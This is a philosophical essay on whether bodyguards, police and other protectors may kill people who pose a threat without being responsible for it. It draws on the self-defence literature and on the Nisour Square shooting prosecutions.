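# May bodyguards, police officers and other professional protectors kill a person who is not responsible for the threat they pose?

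## Why it matters who does the killing

The ethics of self-defence concerns when, and on what grounds, one person may harm another to prevent harm. In the easiest case, only a lethal shot will stop a would-be murderer. Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that the intended victim may fire that shot, and that a passer-by, a police officer or a bodyguard may fire it on the victim's behalf. A harder case is the nonresponsible threat, someone who will kill another person unless stopped but is not morally responsible for it, because they have no control over their movements, are not of sound mind, or have no way of knowing what they are about to cause. Philosophers disagree about whether the victim may kill such a person, and also about whether anyone else may. The second disagreement bears on professional defenders, the people whose job is to protect others by force if need be, because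 they are usually not the intended victim.

The standard example comes from Robert Nozick (1974). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the wind blows a woman down a well with a man trapped at the bottom. He has a ray gun and can vaporise her as she falls. If he doesn't, she will crush him to death but survive herself. She has done nothing at all, yet most people think that he may shoot.

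In a variant of the case, the man in the well has no gun, but his paid bodyguard is standing at the top with one. The woman is as innocent as before, and the choice is still between her life and his. The person with the gun could also be a friend or a stranger. People who feel sure about what the man himself may do often feel less sure about what a stranger may do. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994), thought that common opinion firmly supports outside help against an innocent attacker only when the helper has a special tie to the victim, as a husband or parent does. The legal theorist George Fletcher disagreed, and held that any adequate theory must let outsiders take the victim's side. A bodyguard is closer to the client than a passer-by is, but much less close than a parent, and so doesn't fit well as either an outsider or someone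 with a special tie.

### Three ways to justify a killing

People have a stringent right not to be killed, so anyone who defends a killing has to explain why that right did not rule it out. One possible answer is that the person killed had no such right in the circumstances. Suppose a jealous man is trying to murder his rival, who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The rival does not wrong the attacker by killing him, because the attacker is *liable* to the harm. Theorists disagree about whether he forfeited his right or whether the right never covered such a situation, but they mostly agree on the consequences of liability. Christie (2022) takes a list of four from the philosopher Jonathan Quong: harming a liable person does not wrong them, they may not fight back, third parties may intervene against them, and nobody owes them compensation afterwards. The third matters most for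 professional protectors, because they intervene on behalf of others.

A *lesser-evil justification* overrides a person's right not to be killed but doesn't remove it. For example, an engineer might turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side-track, where it kills one workman. The workman never lost his right, which explains the common view that someone owes compensation for his death. It also explains why the harm prevented has to be much greater than the harm done.

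The remaining kind of justification is an *agent-relative permission*, or prerogative, which allows people to give their own interests, or those of people close to them, more weight than a stranger must give those interests. For example, nobody has to give up both legs to save a stranger's life, although a life is worth more than a pair of legs. Philosophers first used such permissions to explain why people may decline to help, and it is far more contentious to use them to explain why people may kill.

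In the well case, one life stands against one, so vaporising the woman is not the lesser evil. It would be if five people were trapped in the well, or if she had only minutes to live anyway. So either she is liable to be killed, or the man has a personal permission to prefer his own life, or he may not shoot. Each possibility gives a different answer about who else may shoot her.

Two limits apply to any justification for harm. Necessity rules out harm when a less harmful option would work well enough. If a man is driving a truck at you and you could stop him by waving an antitank gun and shouting, you may not blow up the truck. Proportionality rules out harm that is excessive for the good achieved. Someone about to be slapped for spilling tomato juice may not use a flamethrower to prevent it, even if nothing else would work.

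Whether harm is excessive depends on who suffers it. McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which governs harm to people who are liable to some of it, from wide proportionality, which governs harm to people who are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual intuitions are that a defender may kill a whole gang of murderous attackers to save one victim, but may kill one innocent person only to save a considerably larger number of people. How many people a bodyguard may kill for a single client therefore depends on whether those people are liable. The necessity requirement also seems stricter when the attacker is innocent. McMahan argued in 1994 that the victim of an innocent attacker must retreat if retreating is at least as safe as killing, and may even have to use a disabling shot that leaves a very small risk of death. On his view, neither requirement applies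 when the attacker is to blame.

A justified act is not wrong, whereas an excused act is wrong but the agent is not to blame for it. The most natural excuse for killing the falling woman is terror at one's own imminent death, and a bodyguard standing safely at the top of the well lacks that excuse. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, conceded that a person may have an excuse for a wrongful killing that saves their own life, while an outsider who did the same would have none. So if the man in the well has only an excuse, it does not extend to anyone who kills on his behalf. It would also be odd to train and equip people for conduct whose only defence is that fear overwhelmed them.

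### Is the falling woman liable?

Thomson thought that she is, or at any rate that she lacks the right not to be killed, which comes to the same thing here. The argument starts with a villain who drives a truck at you in a meadow. You may blow up the truck. Next, the driver is a blameless man whom someone has injected with a drug that made him temporarily insane. You may still blow it up, so his fault was never what gave you permission. Last, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards the deck where you lie sunbathing, and you can save yourself only by shifting your awning so that he slides past you to his death on the road below. Thomson thought you may do that as well, so it cannot have been the aggression either. What the three have in common is that each will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Applied to the well, the reasoning runs:

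1. The man has a right that the woman not kill him.
2. If she lands on him she will kill him, and will thereby violate that right.
3. She will land on him unless he kills her.
4. So, in the circumstances, she has no right that he not kill her.

The argument depends most on its second step, which Thomson defended with the case of the drugged driver. He surely has no right to run you down, which means that you have a claim that he not do it. If he does it anyway, he infringes your claim, though he has a perfect excuse. A person can therefore violate a right without being at fault. Thomson held that a person can also do so without exercising agency. If a piano falls on Alfred and he dies, the piano killed him, and a falling person can kill in the same way. A bystander such as the workman on the side-track, however, was not going to kill anyone, so he keeps his right not to be killed.

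If this is correct, it hardly matters who shoots. The man in the well may fire because the woman will otherwise violate his right. Thomson called this an "entirely impersonal fact", and a third party can act on it as well as the man can. Thomson's one reservation was about meddling, since people should sometimes be left to handle their own conflicts, but it stops applying well before a life is at stake. The third party may also choose to do nothing.

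The standard objection is that a boulder falling down the well would have the same result, and boulders do not violate rights. Rights constrain those who can act on them, and the falling woman cannot stop herself from landing any more than the boulder can. Thomson's defenders can reply that only moral agents have duties, which excludes boulders, and that people sometimes fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a promise to meet for lunch. This reply helps only a little, because a person who forgets lunch could usually have written it down, while the woman may have had no earlier chance to prevent her fall.

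Michael Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, and McMahan, writing independently in the same year, took the opposite view. On their responsibility account, a person is liable to be killed only if morally responsible for the threat they pose, which for Otsuka requires a sound mind, control of one's actions and awareness of the danger. McMahan holds that even a careful motorist whose well-kept car skids towards a pedestrian is liable to be killed, if that is the only way to save the pedestrian, because she knew that driving carries risks and chose to drive. The woman in the well made no such choice, so she keeps her right not to be killed.

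Their argument compares a nonresponsible threat with an innocent bystander. It is normally wrong to kill a bystander in the course of saving one other person, and there is no morally significant difference between the two. So it is normally wrong to kill a nonresponsible threat, whether to save oneself or somebody else. Otsuka extended the reasoning from the bystander to the falling person and then to the attacker whose drink someone has spiked. A reader of his later book, in Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), found this conclusion surprising and "counterintuitive".

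It is surprising, and it depends mostly on the claim that there is no significant difference. In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan (2018) supports this claim with three hypothetical shootings. In the first, a murderer is about to kill a victim, who can shoot him first, but the bullet will pass through the murderer and kill an innocent person standing behind him. In the second, the innocent person stands in front, so the bullet must pass through her to reach the murderer. In the third, the victim has a weaker gun and must shoot her out of the way before he can shoot the murderer. McMahan takes it as obvious that a disinterested outsider may not kill her to save one life, even when she stands behind the murderer. The third case closely resembles the well case, since in both the shooter deliberately kills an innocent person because removing her will save him.

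The philosopher Helen Frowe gives the most developed reply. She argues that the falling woman, unlike the person blocking the line of fire, is herself going to kill the man. If the woman could steer as she fell, she would have to do so, even at some harm to herself, and others may impose that harm on her when she cannot take it on. Frowe does not think this duty requires her to accept death. But she thinks that the harm of killing the woman, minus the harm the woman ought to bear, is small enough to be a lesser evil than the man's death. This justification is available to outsiders as well as victims, so Frowe agrees with Thomson about the bodyguard, and with McMahan that the woman has forfeited nothing. McMahan answers that the woman cannot have a duty to do what is beyond her power, and that nobody can enforce a duty she does not have. As in the boulder case, they disagree about whether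 a person who can do nothing can still owe something.

The strongest objection to the responsibility account is that it requires too much of victims. In McMahan's opening example, a boy of about twelve, whom adults have abducted, lied to and drugged, will kill a soldier unless the soldier shoots him. On this account the soldier must normally let himself be killed. Thomson had already called a demand of this sort "excessively high-minded". McMahan admits that he shares the intuition that the soldier may shoot, but tries to explain it away by saying that people mistake an excuse for a permission and apply to innocent attackers a judgement they formed about guilty ones. He may be right, but a theorist could say the same of almost any inconvenient intuition. McMahan was less certain in 1994, when he ended his article without a verdict because he had found no convincing justification for killing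 innocent attackers but had good reasons not to give up the belief that it is permissible.

Quong agrees with McMahan that the woman violates no right, since an unconscious person pushed off a cliff can no more violate a right than a boulder can, or a giant falling baby, his example in Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012). But he agrees with Thomson that the man may shoot her, because morality gives each person a prerogative to put somewhat more weight on their own life than it has impersonally. Quong defends this position against the dominant view in his book *The morality of defensive force*. The woman keeps her right not to be killed, and the man permissibly infringes it. She has the same prerogative, so she may shoot him if she has a ray gun too.

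A permission like that could allow far too much. Thomson tested any such proposal with the case of a starving prisoner whose captors put a plump baby in the cell. If preferring one's own life can justify killing the innocent, defenders of the permission must explain why the prisoner may not eat the baby. Quong answers that the prerogative does not extend to using people. The man in the well would be fine if the woman were not there, and killing her only puts him back in that position. By contrast, the prisoner would starve without the baby, and someone who grabs a bystander as a shield against a bullet needs the bystander's body. Quong thinks it is much worse to kill a person in order to use them than to kill a person who is in the way.

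This answer has trouble with bystanders who are merely in the way. In another of Thomson's cases, a villain is shooting at you, and your only escape is across a footbridge that will hold one person. A man is already on it. You would be fine if he were not there, yet hardly anyone thinks you may run onto the bridge and topple him into the valley. Quong replies that you would be using the space he occupies, to which he has a right, but critics have found this a stretched sense of using a person. McMahan made a more general complaint about partiality in 1994, arguing that if we need a further principle to distinguish the people one may kill from those one may not, then that principle explains the permission, rather than the victim's preference for their own life.

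### What follows for the bodyguard

If Thomson is right and the woman is liable, the stranger at the top of the well may shoot her, and so may the bodyguard, for the same reason. The contract might oblige the bodyguard to shoot when the stranger is free not to, but it isn't what makes the shooting permissible, since the bodyguard could permissibly shoot her without it. Frowe's view has the same implication.

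If Otsuka and McMahan are right instead, the man in the well may not shoot. He also cannot authorise a bodyguard to shoot for him, because a client cannot pass on a permission he does not have. A clear contract and a willing guard would not change that.

Who shoots matters in its own right only if the victim's permission to kill rests on a permission to favour his own life, as Quong holds and Nancy Davis argued before him. On this view, the man may shoot the woman, but a stranger has no special reason to prefer the man's life to hers, and nothing about her gives the stranger one. Whether a bodyguard may shoot depends on whether the man's permission to favour his own life also covers what someone else does for him.

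Thomson thought this approach mistaken, and one of the objections bears directly on paid protection. Thomson said that if I may do something to preserve my own life, then surely I may also do it for a person I love. But if the permission covers only the people one loves, a man too boring for anyone to love lacks a defence that a more likeable man would have. If he has money, he can hire a bodyguard. If the bodyguard may then do everything a friend could have done, the permission can be bought, which may sound worse. If not, a bodyguard is permitted to do less for a client than a devoted friend would be.

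The woman has the same prerogative as the man, and she could have a bodyguard too. If permissions of this kind pass from client to guard, each guard might be permitted to do what would kill the other's client, which is a further oddity. McMahan noticed the same symmetry among relatives in 1994. If the victim's family may step in against an innocent attacker, it seems that the attacker's family may step in against the victim. The symmetry does not arise on Thomson's account, on which only the man has a right that someone is about to violate.

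The number of attackers also complicates the question. Suppose ten innocent attackers threaten one person. McMahan thought the victim might be permitted to kill all ten, but found it implausible that a disinterested outsider would be. Whether a bodyguard may kill all ten could therefore depend on whether the bodyguard shares the client's permission or is treated as an outsider.

So far, the bodyguard's permission to kill has come either from the client or from a fact about the threat. But a protective role or public office might create a permission that the client never had. That permission could hold even if McMahan is right about the man in the well. A job can also remove permissions. Even if any stranger may kill a liable person, a police officer might owe that person patience or care that a stranger does not, for instance when the person is mentally ill. On Thomson's view, removing permissions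 would be the main way a job could affect what its holder may do.

Some philosophers doubt that jobs can do either of these things. In the interview, Quong describes a dispute between writers such as McMahan, David Rodin and Cécile Fabre, who apply the morality of individual self-defence to soldiers and other agents of institutions with little change, and Michael Walzer, who denies that it is a guide to what those agents may do. Quong thought the truth was more complicated than either side allows. The dispute is mostly about war, but it extends to anyone who carries a weapon on behalf of an institution.

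There are three possible reasons to treat a professional protector differently from a stranger. The first is agency, meaning that the defender acts in the client's place and with the client's permission. Payment is incidental on this view, so an unpaid friend whom the victim has asked for help is as good a proxy as a bodyguard, and a stranger might become one if the man in the well shouts up to them to shoot. The second is that the role of protector changes what a person may do, whether or not the protected person authorised anything. This would matter for a guard protecting a small child, who cannot authorise a killing. It would give an unpaid friend no extra permission unless friendship is itself a role of the right kind. The third is public authority, which gives the extra permission only to officials who act in the name of a political community under its law. On this view, a private bodyguard,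 however well trained, may do no more than a stranger.

Where strangers have no permission of their own to kill the woman, the predictions are these:

| Source of the permission | Paid bodyguard | Unpaid friend | Passing stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | May kill if the client authorises it | May kill if the victim authorises it | May not, unless the victim authorises it on the spot |
| Role | May kill, even without the client's authorisation | May not as a protector, though perhaps as a friend | May not |
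| Public authority | May not, unless also a public official | May not | May not |

A friend has a personal stake in whether the threatened man lives, and a prerogative to protect the people one cares about might let the friend shoot without anyone's authorisation. A bodyguard may not care about the client at all, in which case this prerogative might not cover the bodyguard.

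## Contract guards at Nisour Square, 2007: what a contract adds

The most obvious difference between a bodyguard and a passing stranger is that the bodyguard has a contract. Whether a contract can change what the bodyguard may do to other people is partly a legal question, and American courts spent more than ten years on a relevant case, the Nisour Square shootings.

In 2007 the US State Department was paying a private firm, Blackwater, to protect its diplomats in Iraq. On 16 September a car bomb exploded near one of them in Baghdad. *United States v. Slatten* (2017), a D.C. Circuit appeals ruling, describes in detail what happened next. A Blackwater team called Raven 23 set out in four armoured vehicles to support the diplomat's evacuation. Its shift leader disobeyed orders and took the convoy to Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle he meant to lock down.

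The guards and the Iraqi police stopped traffic. Two or three minutes later, someone in the convoy shot Ahmed Al-Rubia'y, the driver of a white Kia, in the forehead. The trial court's 2019 opinion in *United States v. Slatten* describes him as a medical student. His mother was in the passenger seat, screaming for her son. Two Iraqi police officers went to the car and gestured to the convoy to stop shooting. Then the vehicle in front moved away, and the Kia rolled forward with its driver dead. The guards fired on it with rifles and grenades, killing his mother and setting the car on fire.

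The guards then fired farther south, past the Kia, and hit people who were hiding or running away. One man had his hands in the air when a guard shot him in the stomach. In all, the guards killed 14 civilians and wounded 17. In a letter, the U.S. Department of Justice (2017) put the total killed or wounded at 32 and called the shooting unprovoked.

The guards said they had acted in self-defence against a suspected car bomb and incoming fire. They had some reason to be nervous, since a car bomb had gone off in the same square earlier that year and a Blackwater analyst had recently warned that bombers might use a car of the Kia's type. The defence said the Kia pulled out of a line of stopped cars and drove straight at the convoy. One guard told investigators that the driver had ignored his hand signals and a thrown water bottle. The prosecution said the Kia stood still until Nicholas Slatten,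 a sniper who hated Iraqis, killed its driver. Law&Crime reported that nobody found any evidence of a bomb. Two witnesses thought they had heard a Kalashnikov, but no witness testified to seeing an insurgent's weapon.

In 2014 a jury convicted Slatten of first-degree murder, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of voluntary manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence. Slatten received a life sentence and the others thirty years and a day. The appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten because his jury had not heard statements in which a colleague said he had shot the driver himself. It upheld the other men's convictions, apart from one count against Liberty, but set aside their thirty-year sentences as cruel and unusual. Slatten's second trial ended with a hung jury, according to Lawfare, and a third jury convicted him of murder in December 2018. The other three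 received new sentences of roughly twelve to fifteen years. President Donald Trump pardoned all four men in December 2020, which ended their punishment but did not establish that the killings were lawful.

### What the contract changed in law

The prosecutors relied on the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which lets American courts try certain people who work abroad for conduct that would be a serious crime on US territory. The guards therefore faced the ordinary federal law of murder and manslaughter. American law generally allows anyone, whether a bodyguard or a stranger, to use deadly force if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent imminent death or serious injury to themselves or someone else. The jury rejected the guards' claim to this defence.

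The contract did affect whether an American court could try the guards. The Act covers employees of a State Department contractor only if their employment relates to supporting the Defense Department's mission overseas. The guards argued that theirs did not, since they were hired to protect diplomats. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, over a partial dissent, because the diplomats were helping to rebuild Iraq, which was also part of the military's mission, and because Blackwater's work freed soldiers who would otherwise have had to escort them. The guards' status as contractors also kept them out of Iraqi courts. Cécile Fabre noted in *In Defence of Mercenarism* (2010) that the American-run occupation authority had removed private contractors from Iraqi jurisdiction, and that the United States prosecuted none of them for crimes in Iraq until December 2008.

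It also affected their sentences. The thirty-year terms came from a statute that punishes the use of a machine gun or explosives in a violent crime, and these men's jobs required them to carry such weapons. The court thought that if the threat had been what they believed it was, using anything less effective would have been negligent. Judges already make allowances for police officers who must decide in a split second how much force to use, and the court said that guards in a war zone deserve even more latitude. But it applied this latitude to the choice of weapon, and held that the men were "still culpable for their decision to fire at all". The court based the latitude on the danger of the place and the nature of the work, which would have been the same for an unpaid volunteer, and not on the contract.

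So the contract did not widen the guards' legal permission to use force. The case settles much less about the moral question, because nobody the guards shot was a genuine threat like the woman falling down the well. The people running from the gunfire were bystanders, and Al-Rubia'y was at most an apparent threat. Thomson, McMahan and Quong disagree about killing the falling woman, but on all three views it is wrong to shoot people who are running away. There might also be practical reasons for the law not to recognise a permission that morality grants, such as the difficulty of checking afterwards whether a guard really had it.

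### Promises and permissions

Morally, a contract is a kind of promise, and a promise can make a permitted act required. You are free to spend Saturday helping a friend move house or to stay at home, but once you have promised to help, you must. A bodyguard's contract can likewise require a defence that a passer-by would be permitted, but not required, to provide.

A promise cannot, however, make a forbidden act permissible. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out that if it could, we could escape any duty by promising someone that we would break it, which is absurd. If you have a duty not to burn down your neighbour's house, promising your brother that you will burn it down does not remove that duty.

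An agreement can make an otherwise forbidden act permissible when the person whose right is at stake agrees to it. A surgeon may cut open a patient who consents, and you may drive off in a car if its owner says so. A contract between a guard and a client is more like two people agreeing that one of them will take a third person's car. The falling woman has not agreed to the contract, so it is hard to see how it could affect her right not to be killed.

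The philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward uses a drowning case to make a similar point about rescue. You can save one drowning person or two others, but not all three, and you have promised to save the one. The promise does not permit you to leave the two to die. Killing is usually harder to justify than failing to save, so a promise that cannot justify leaving people to die is unlikely to justify killing them.

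Some people may doubt the verdict because a lifeguard hired to watch one child might seem entitled to swim to that child first, especially if the parents would otherwise have stayed by the water themselves. But even if the lifeguard may choose whom to rescue, that doesn't permit drowning a stranger to reach the child. The one person in Bazargan-Forward's case would presumably be allowed to save himself, if he were able to, and leave the other two. A promise to rescue him doesn't transfer that freedom to the rescuer, though perhaps his authorising the rescuer to act in his place could.

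### When the guard is unsure

The philosopher Seth Lazar discussed Sidgwick's objection in a 2015 paper about soldiers, who sign contracts, swear oaths and receive orders. Most people think all three give soldiers moral reasons to fight, but these reasons add to the ones soldiers already had. Even soldiers on the just side of a war kill people who are not liable to be killed, including civilians caught in attacks on military targets and enemy soldiers who bear too little responsibility for the threat they pose. If contracts, oaths and orders can never make a forbidden killing permissible, they hardly matter to the ethics of killing in war.

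Lazar resists this conclusion by distinguishing two senses of "permissible". An act is objectively permissible if one may do it given all the facts, including those nobody knows. It is subjectively permissible if one may do it given one's evidence. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug that every test shows to be safe, and it kills the patient because of an allergy nobody could have detected. Prescribing it was objectively wrong but subjectively permissible. Subjective permissibility depends on the person's evidence, not their beliefs, so if a guard panics and shoots a medical student he mistakes for a bomber, his sincerity alone does not make the shooting subjectively permissible.

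Lazar is willing to grant that additional reasons never make an objectively forbidden act permissible, but argues that they can do so for a subjectively forbidden one. Applied to a bodyguard, the reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A contract gives the guard a genuine moral reason to protect the client, but not one strong enough to override an innocent person's right not to be killed. For a guard who knew all the facts, it would never make a forbidden killing permissible.
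2. Guards seldom know all the facts. In particular, they often cannot tell whether an attacker is liable to be killed.
3. So they have to weigh the risk of killing someone who is not liable against the risk of failing a client whom they could rightly have defended. The weight of each risk depends on how likely the mistake is and how bad it would be.
4. The contract makes the second mistake worse, because the guard would be breaking an obligation as well as letting someone die.
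5. If the two risks are nearly balanced, this addition can tip the balance. A shot that the evidence would otherwise forbid then becomes permissible on the same evidence.

Suppose a man with a knife runs at a guard's client, and only a lethal shot will stop him. He may be a hired killer, or he may be in a psychotic episode and not responsible. Assume Otsuka and McMahan are right that he is liable to be killed only if he is responsible. Let the client's death count as a loss of 10, and the killing of an attacker who is not liable as a loss of 30. The guard's evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that the man is responsible.

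If the person posing the threat is responsible for it and the guard holds fire, the client dies when the guard could rightly have saved him, a loss of 10. If the person is not responsible and the guard shoots, the loss is 30, but the client survives, so this is 20 worse than holding fire. Suppose a contract adds 5 to the first loss.

| | Expected loss from holding fire when he is liable | Expected loss from shooting when he is not | On the evidence, the guard |
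|---|---|---|---|
| Without a contract | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | may not shoot |
| With a contract | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | may shoot |

The contract adds the extra 5 only if the attacker is liable. If he is not, then, as Sidgwick's objection implies, the contract cannot oblige the guard to kill him, so it adds nothing. The contract therefore changes the verdict on the evidence but not the objective verdicts, which are that the guard may shoot the man if he is responsible and may not if he isn't.

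On these figures, a contract makes a difference only if the probability that the attacker is responsible is between 57 and 67 per cent. Above that range the guard may shoot even without a contract, and below it he may not shoot even with one. If the probability were 30 per cent, the contract would have to add almost 37 to make shooting permissible, more than three times the weight of the client's life. If it were zero, no contract could make shooting permissible, however much weight it had. In the well case it is zero, because the guard at the top can see that the woman has been blown off her feet. If she is not liable, then on Lazar's argument the guard has no more permission to shoot her than a stranger has.

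The exact numbers are invented, and the method is open to question too. It treats the wrong of killing an innocent person as a quantity to be multiplied by a probability and weighed against other quantities. Someone who thinks that we may kill only when we are nearly certain that the target is liable, much as a jury may convict only when it is sure of guilt, will say that the guard may not shoot at a probability of 60 per cent, whatever the terms of the contract. Lazar's work on risky killing is closer to the weighing approach. Lazar argues that how wrong a killing is depends on the probability that the person killed is not liable, and distinguishes this from how much the killer is to blame. That distinction matters here because a guard with a subjective permission has a justification, at least relative to the evidence, rather than an excuse.

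A more serious objection is that the man with the knife, if he is psychotic, has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, yet he faces a greater risk of being shot because two other people signed a contract. Other facts that have nothing to do with him can also raise that risk. If he were running at two people instead of one, the guard might reasonably shoot on weaker evidence. But a guard and a client cannot simply decide between themselves how many people are in danger. If a contract lowers the required probability, a stricter contract should lower it further, and Sidgwick's absurdity returns on a smaller scale. A defender of the argument can reply that there is a limit to the weight of a promise, however strictly it is worded. That seems right, but the lower the limit, the fewer the cases in which the contract makes a difference.

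A contractual duty to protect would have made very little difference at Nisour Square. There was almost no evidence that the people running away were liable to be killed, so a duty to protect someone else could not have made it permissible to shoot them. The Kia is a harder case if the defence's account is true, because a car driving at a convoy after a bombing is some evidence of an attack. Even then, the diplomat was not travelling with Raven 23, and the guard who said he had shot the driver said he feared for his own life and his teammates'. A contract to protect diplomats adds little to the reasons people already have to protect themselves and their colleagues.

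### Does being paid matter?

The reasoning so far has not depended on whether the protector is paid. Many people find paid killing troubling in a way that unpaid defence is not, and others assume that a paid professional must have some permission to kill that an amateur lacks. Fabre's defence of mercenaries helps test both views, because Fabre thinks that people may sell lethal force, including as part of an armed security detail for a high-ranking official, and explains where the right to sell it comes from.

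Fabre bases the right to sell defensive killing on the importance of making justified defence possible, and not mainly on the freedom to choose one's occupation. That freedom may explain why a private soldier may offer to work, but it does not explain why a state may hire him, since the state is not trying to earn a living. Doctors may charge for saving lives, and arms manufacturers may sell guns to people who need them to defend themselves. Fabre argues that giving a victim a gun is morally much like killing the attacker on the victim's behalf, so if one may sell the gun, one may also sell the killing. The argument applies only where the killing would be permissible anyway. Don Corleone's henchman has no right to sell his services against shopkeepers who refuse to pay protection money, because nobody may kill those shopkeepers. Fabre emphasises that the argument does not support the way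 the United States used private contractors in Iraq.

We can test whether payment matters by changing only the fee. A guard who shoots a would-be assassin acts permissibly whether he is paid or a volunteer. The henchman would act just as wrongly if he killed the shopkeepers as a favour. And if a stranger may not shoot the falling woman, paying him a thousand pounds first does not make it permissible. In these cases, whether the killing is permissible depends on whether the person killed was liable or the defender had some other justification, not on the payment.

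Fabre's critics reply that payment makes things worse. *Wrong of mercenarism* lists recent objections, including that fighting for profit is inherently wrong, that private force distributes security unfairly, that it lets states and firms escape democratic accountability, and that it encourages conflicts to escalate. Only the first is about the fee itself. Fabre answers that soldiers in regular armies often enlist for the money too, and that people who go into banking or medicine for the money do not lose their right to practise. The other objections may be good reasons to regulate or even ban the industry, but they do not show that a particular guard who shot an assassin did wrong. Fabre accepts that it would be reasonable to outlaw the use of mercenaries if it increased violence, and proposes a rule that no employer could hold a private soldier to a contractual duty to break the laws of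 war.

Payment could still matter indirectly under Lazar's argument, if a larger fee gave the guard a stronger reason to protect the client. But then a rich client could pay to have attackers shot on weaker evidence, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, the guard's promise carries weight because the client relies on it and has made no other arrangements. An unpaid friend who said "don't hire anyone, I'll look after you" would be equally bound.

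## A client who authorises a bodyguard to act in their place

A contract mostly sets out what a guard must do for a client. A client could also tell the guard, "If my life is in danger and I can't protect myself, do whatever I would be permitted to do." Suppose the man in the well has said this to his bodyguard, who agreed. The woman is falling, the man is unarmed, and the guard at the top has the ray gun. Suppose also that Quong is right that the man could permissibly shoot her to save himself, even though she keeps her right not to be killed, and that a passing stranger could not. The guard's promise to protect the man doesn't affect what the guard may do to her, but the instruction might, because the man is trying to share a permission he has.

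### Why a permission might not be shareable

An early argument that he cannot share it comes from an article about abortion. Davis (1984), in *Abortion and Self-Defense*, noticed that writers on every side of that debate assumed that if a pregnant woman may defend her life against the fetus, a doctor may help her. Davis thought this did not follow, and used an example of two mountain climbers to explain why.

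Alice is standing on a narrow ledge directly below Ben's when a rockslide sweeps him off. If he lands on her ledge, he will probably survive, but he will crush her to death. She can save herself by tugging his rope to deflect him, but then he will fall down the mountain and die.

Davis asks what could justify Alice in pulling the rope. The victim of a hostile attacker can point to the attacker's malice, and the victim of a psychotic attacker can point out that the attacker is more likely than the victim to later harm other people. Anyone can recognise these differences, so anyone may act on them. (The second is doubtful when the psychosis is temporary, since a man whose drink was spiked is no more dangerous a week later than anybody else.) But there is no such difference between Alice and Ben, since it is only luck that he is the one falling. If Alice may pull the rope, it is because her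 life has a special value to her. Ben's life has the same special value to him, so he may try to land on her ledge.

Now suppose that a third climber can reach the rope. Davis gives two reasons to doubt that this climber may act on Alice's permission. First, the third climber does not have Alice's reason for pulling the rope. Someone who loves Alice might not want to live without her, but Alice can say, "I cannot go on living if I am killed." Second, Ben's permission is as strong as Alice's. If the third climber could act on hers, they could also act on his, and would have no reason to favour either. Davis suggests that a disinterested person who intervenes might have to choose fairly, perhaps by tossing a coin.

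On this argument, a person may do some things that nobody else may do for them. Davis pointed out that someone could consistently hold that a woman may perform a life-saving abortion on herself but that no doctor may help her. Davis thought that the doctor may help, but for a reason that concerns the fetus's dependence on the woman's body rather than self-defence.

Davis allows that people with a special tie to one of the two, such as friends, may be permitted to take sides. But Davis is sceptical about purely financial or professional ties, and suggests that doctors would not be acting rightly if they performed the abortion simply because someone offered them a fee. This seems to count against bodyguards who take sides because they are paid. However, authorising a bodyguard is different from paying one. Davis's third climber is a bystander who appeals to Alice's own permission to act, without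 any authorisation from her. Alice might be able to give that authorisation by asking for help.

### Vesting a permission in someone else

In *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy* (2018), Saba Bazargan-Forward argues that a client can vest in a bodyguard her permission to favour her own life. The guard then exercises the permission on her behalf, but it remains hers. Similarly, a shareholder who sends a proxy to vote at a company meeting still owns the shares, and the proxy's vote counts because of them. Vesting a permission differs from transferring it. If you transfer a concert ticket to a friend, your friend can go to the concert and you no longer can. If the client transferred her permission, it would allow the guard to favour the guard's own life, not hers.

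To show how this is possible, Bazargan-Forward separates three elements of a right: the demand it makes on other people, the conduct it protects, and the status that grounds it. For example, a householder has a right to prune her apple tree. The right demands that other people not stop her, protects the pruning, and rests on her status as the tree's owner. If she asks a neighbour to do the pruning, other people must not stop the neighbour either, even though the neighbour doesn't own the tree.

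The man in the well is permitted to save his life because it is his, and no instruction can make it the guard's. Vesting doesn't change whose life it is. It only extends the protected conduct to include what the guard does for the man. Davis is therefore right that a third party cannot have Alice's reason, but the guard does not need to have the man's reason if he can act on it for the man.

The tree example is easier than the well example in one respect, because the householder owns the tree, whereas the man does not own the woman's life. Two people cannot normally agree between themselves that one of them may harm a third. But if Quong is right, the man already has a permission to harm the woman, and the only question is whether someone else may act on it for him.

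Bazargan-Forward tests the idea on a rescue. A client and two strangers are drowning, and there is time to save either the client or both of the strangers. Suppose, as he stipulates, that people may give their own lives five times the weight of a stranger's. Then it matters who is choosing:

| Who chooses | Weight of the client's life | Weight of the two strangers' lives | May the chooser save the client? |
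|---|---|---|---|
| The client | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| A passer-by | 1 | 2 | No |
| A guard, without vesting | 1 | 2 | No |
| A guard, with vesting | 5 | 2 | Yes |

The guard may give the client's life no more priority than the client could. If six strangers were drowning, both the client and a guard acting in the client's place would have to put the strangers' lives first. The weight of 5 represents how far the client may morally prefer their own life, and doesn't show that it is really worth more than two other lives.

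The two strangers may feel cheated, since the guard would have had to save them if the client had said nothing. Bazargan-Forward argues that vesting is not unfair to the people who lose by it. One way to defend this is to imagine that the client could have reached the lifebelt himself. The strangers would have had no complaint if he had kept it. They have lost only the benefit of his being unable to reach it, and it is hard to see why they should be entitled to that. They could also have authorised someone to put them first, though this point is weaker in practice because people who can afford a bodyguard are much more likely to have someone nearby to authorise.

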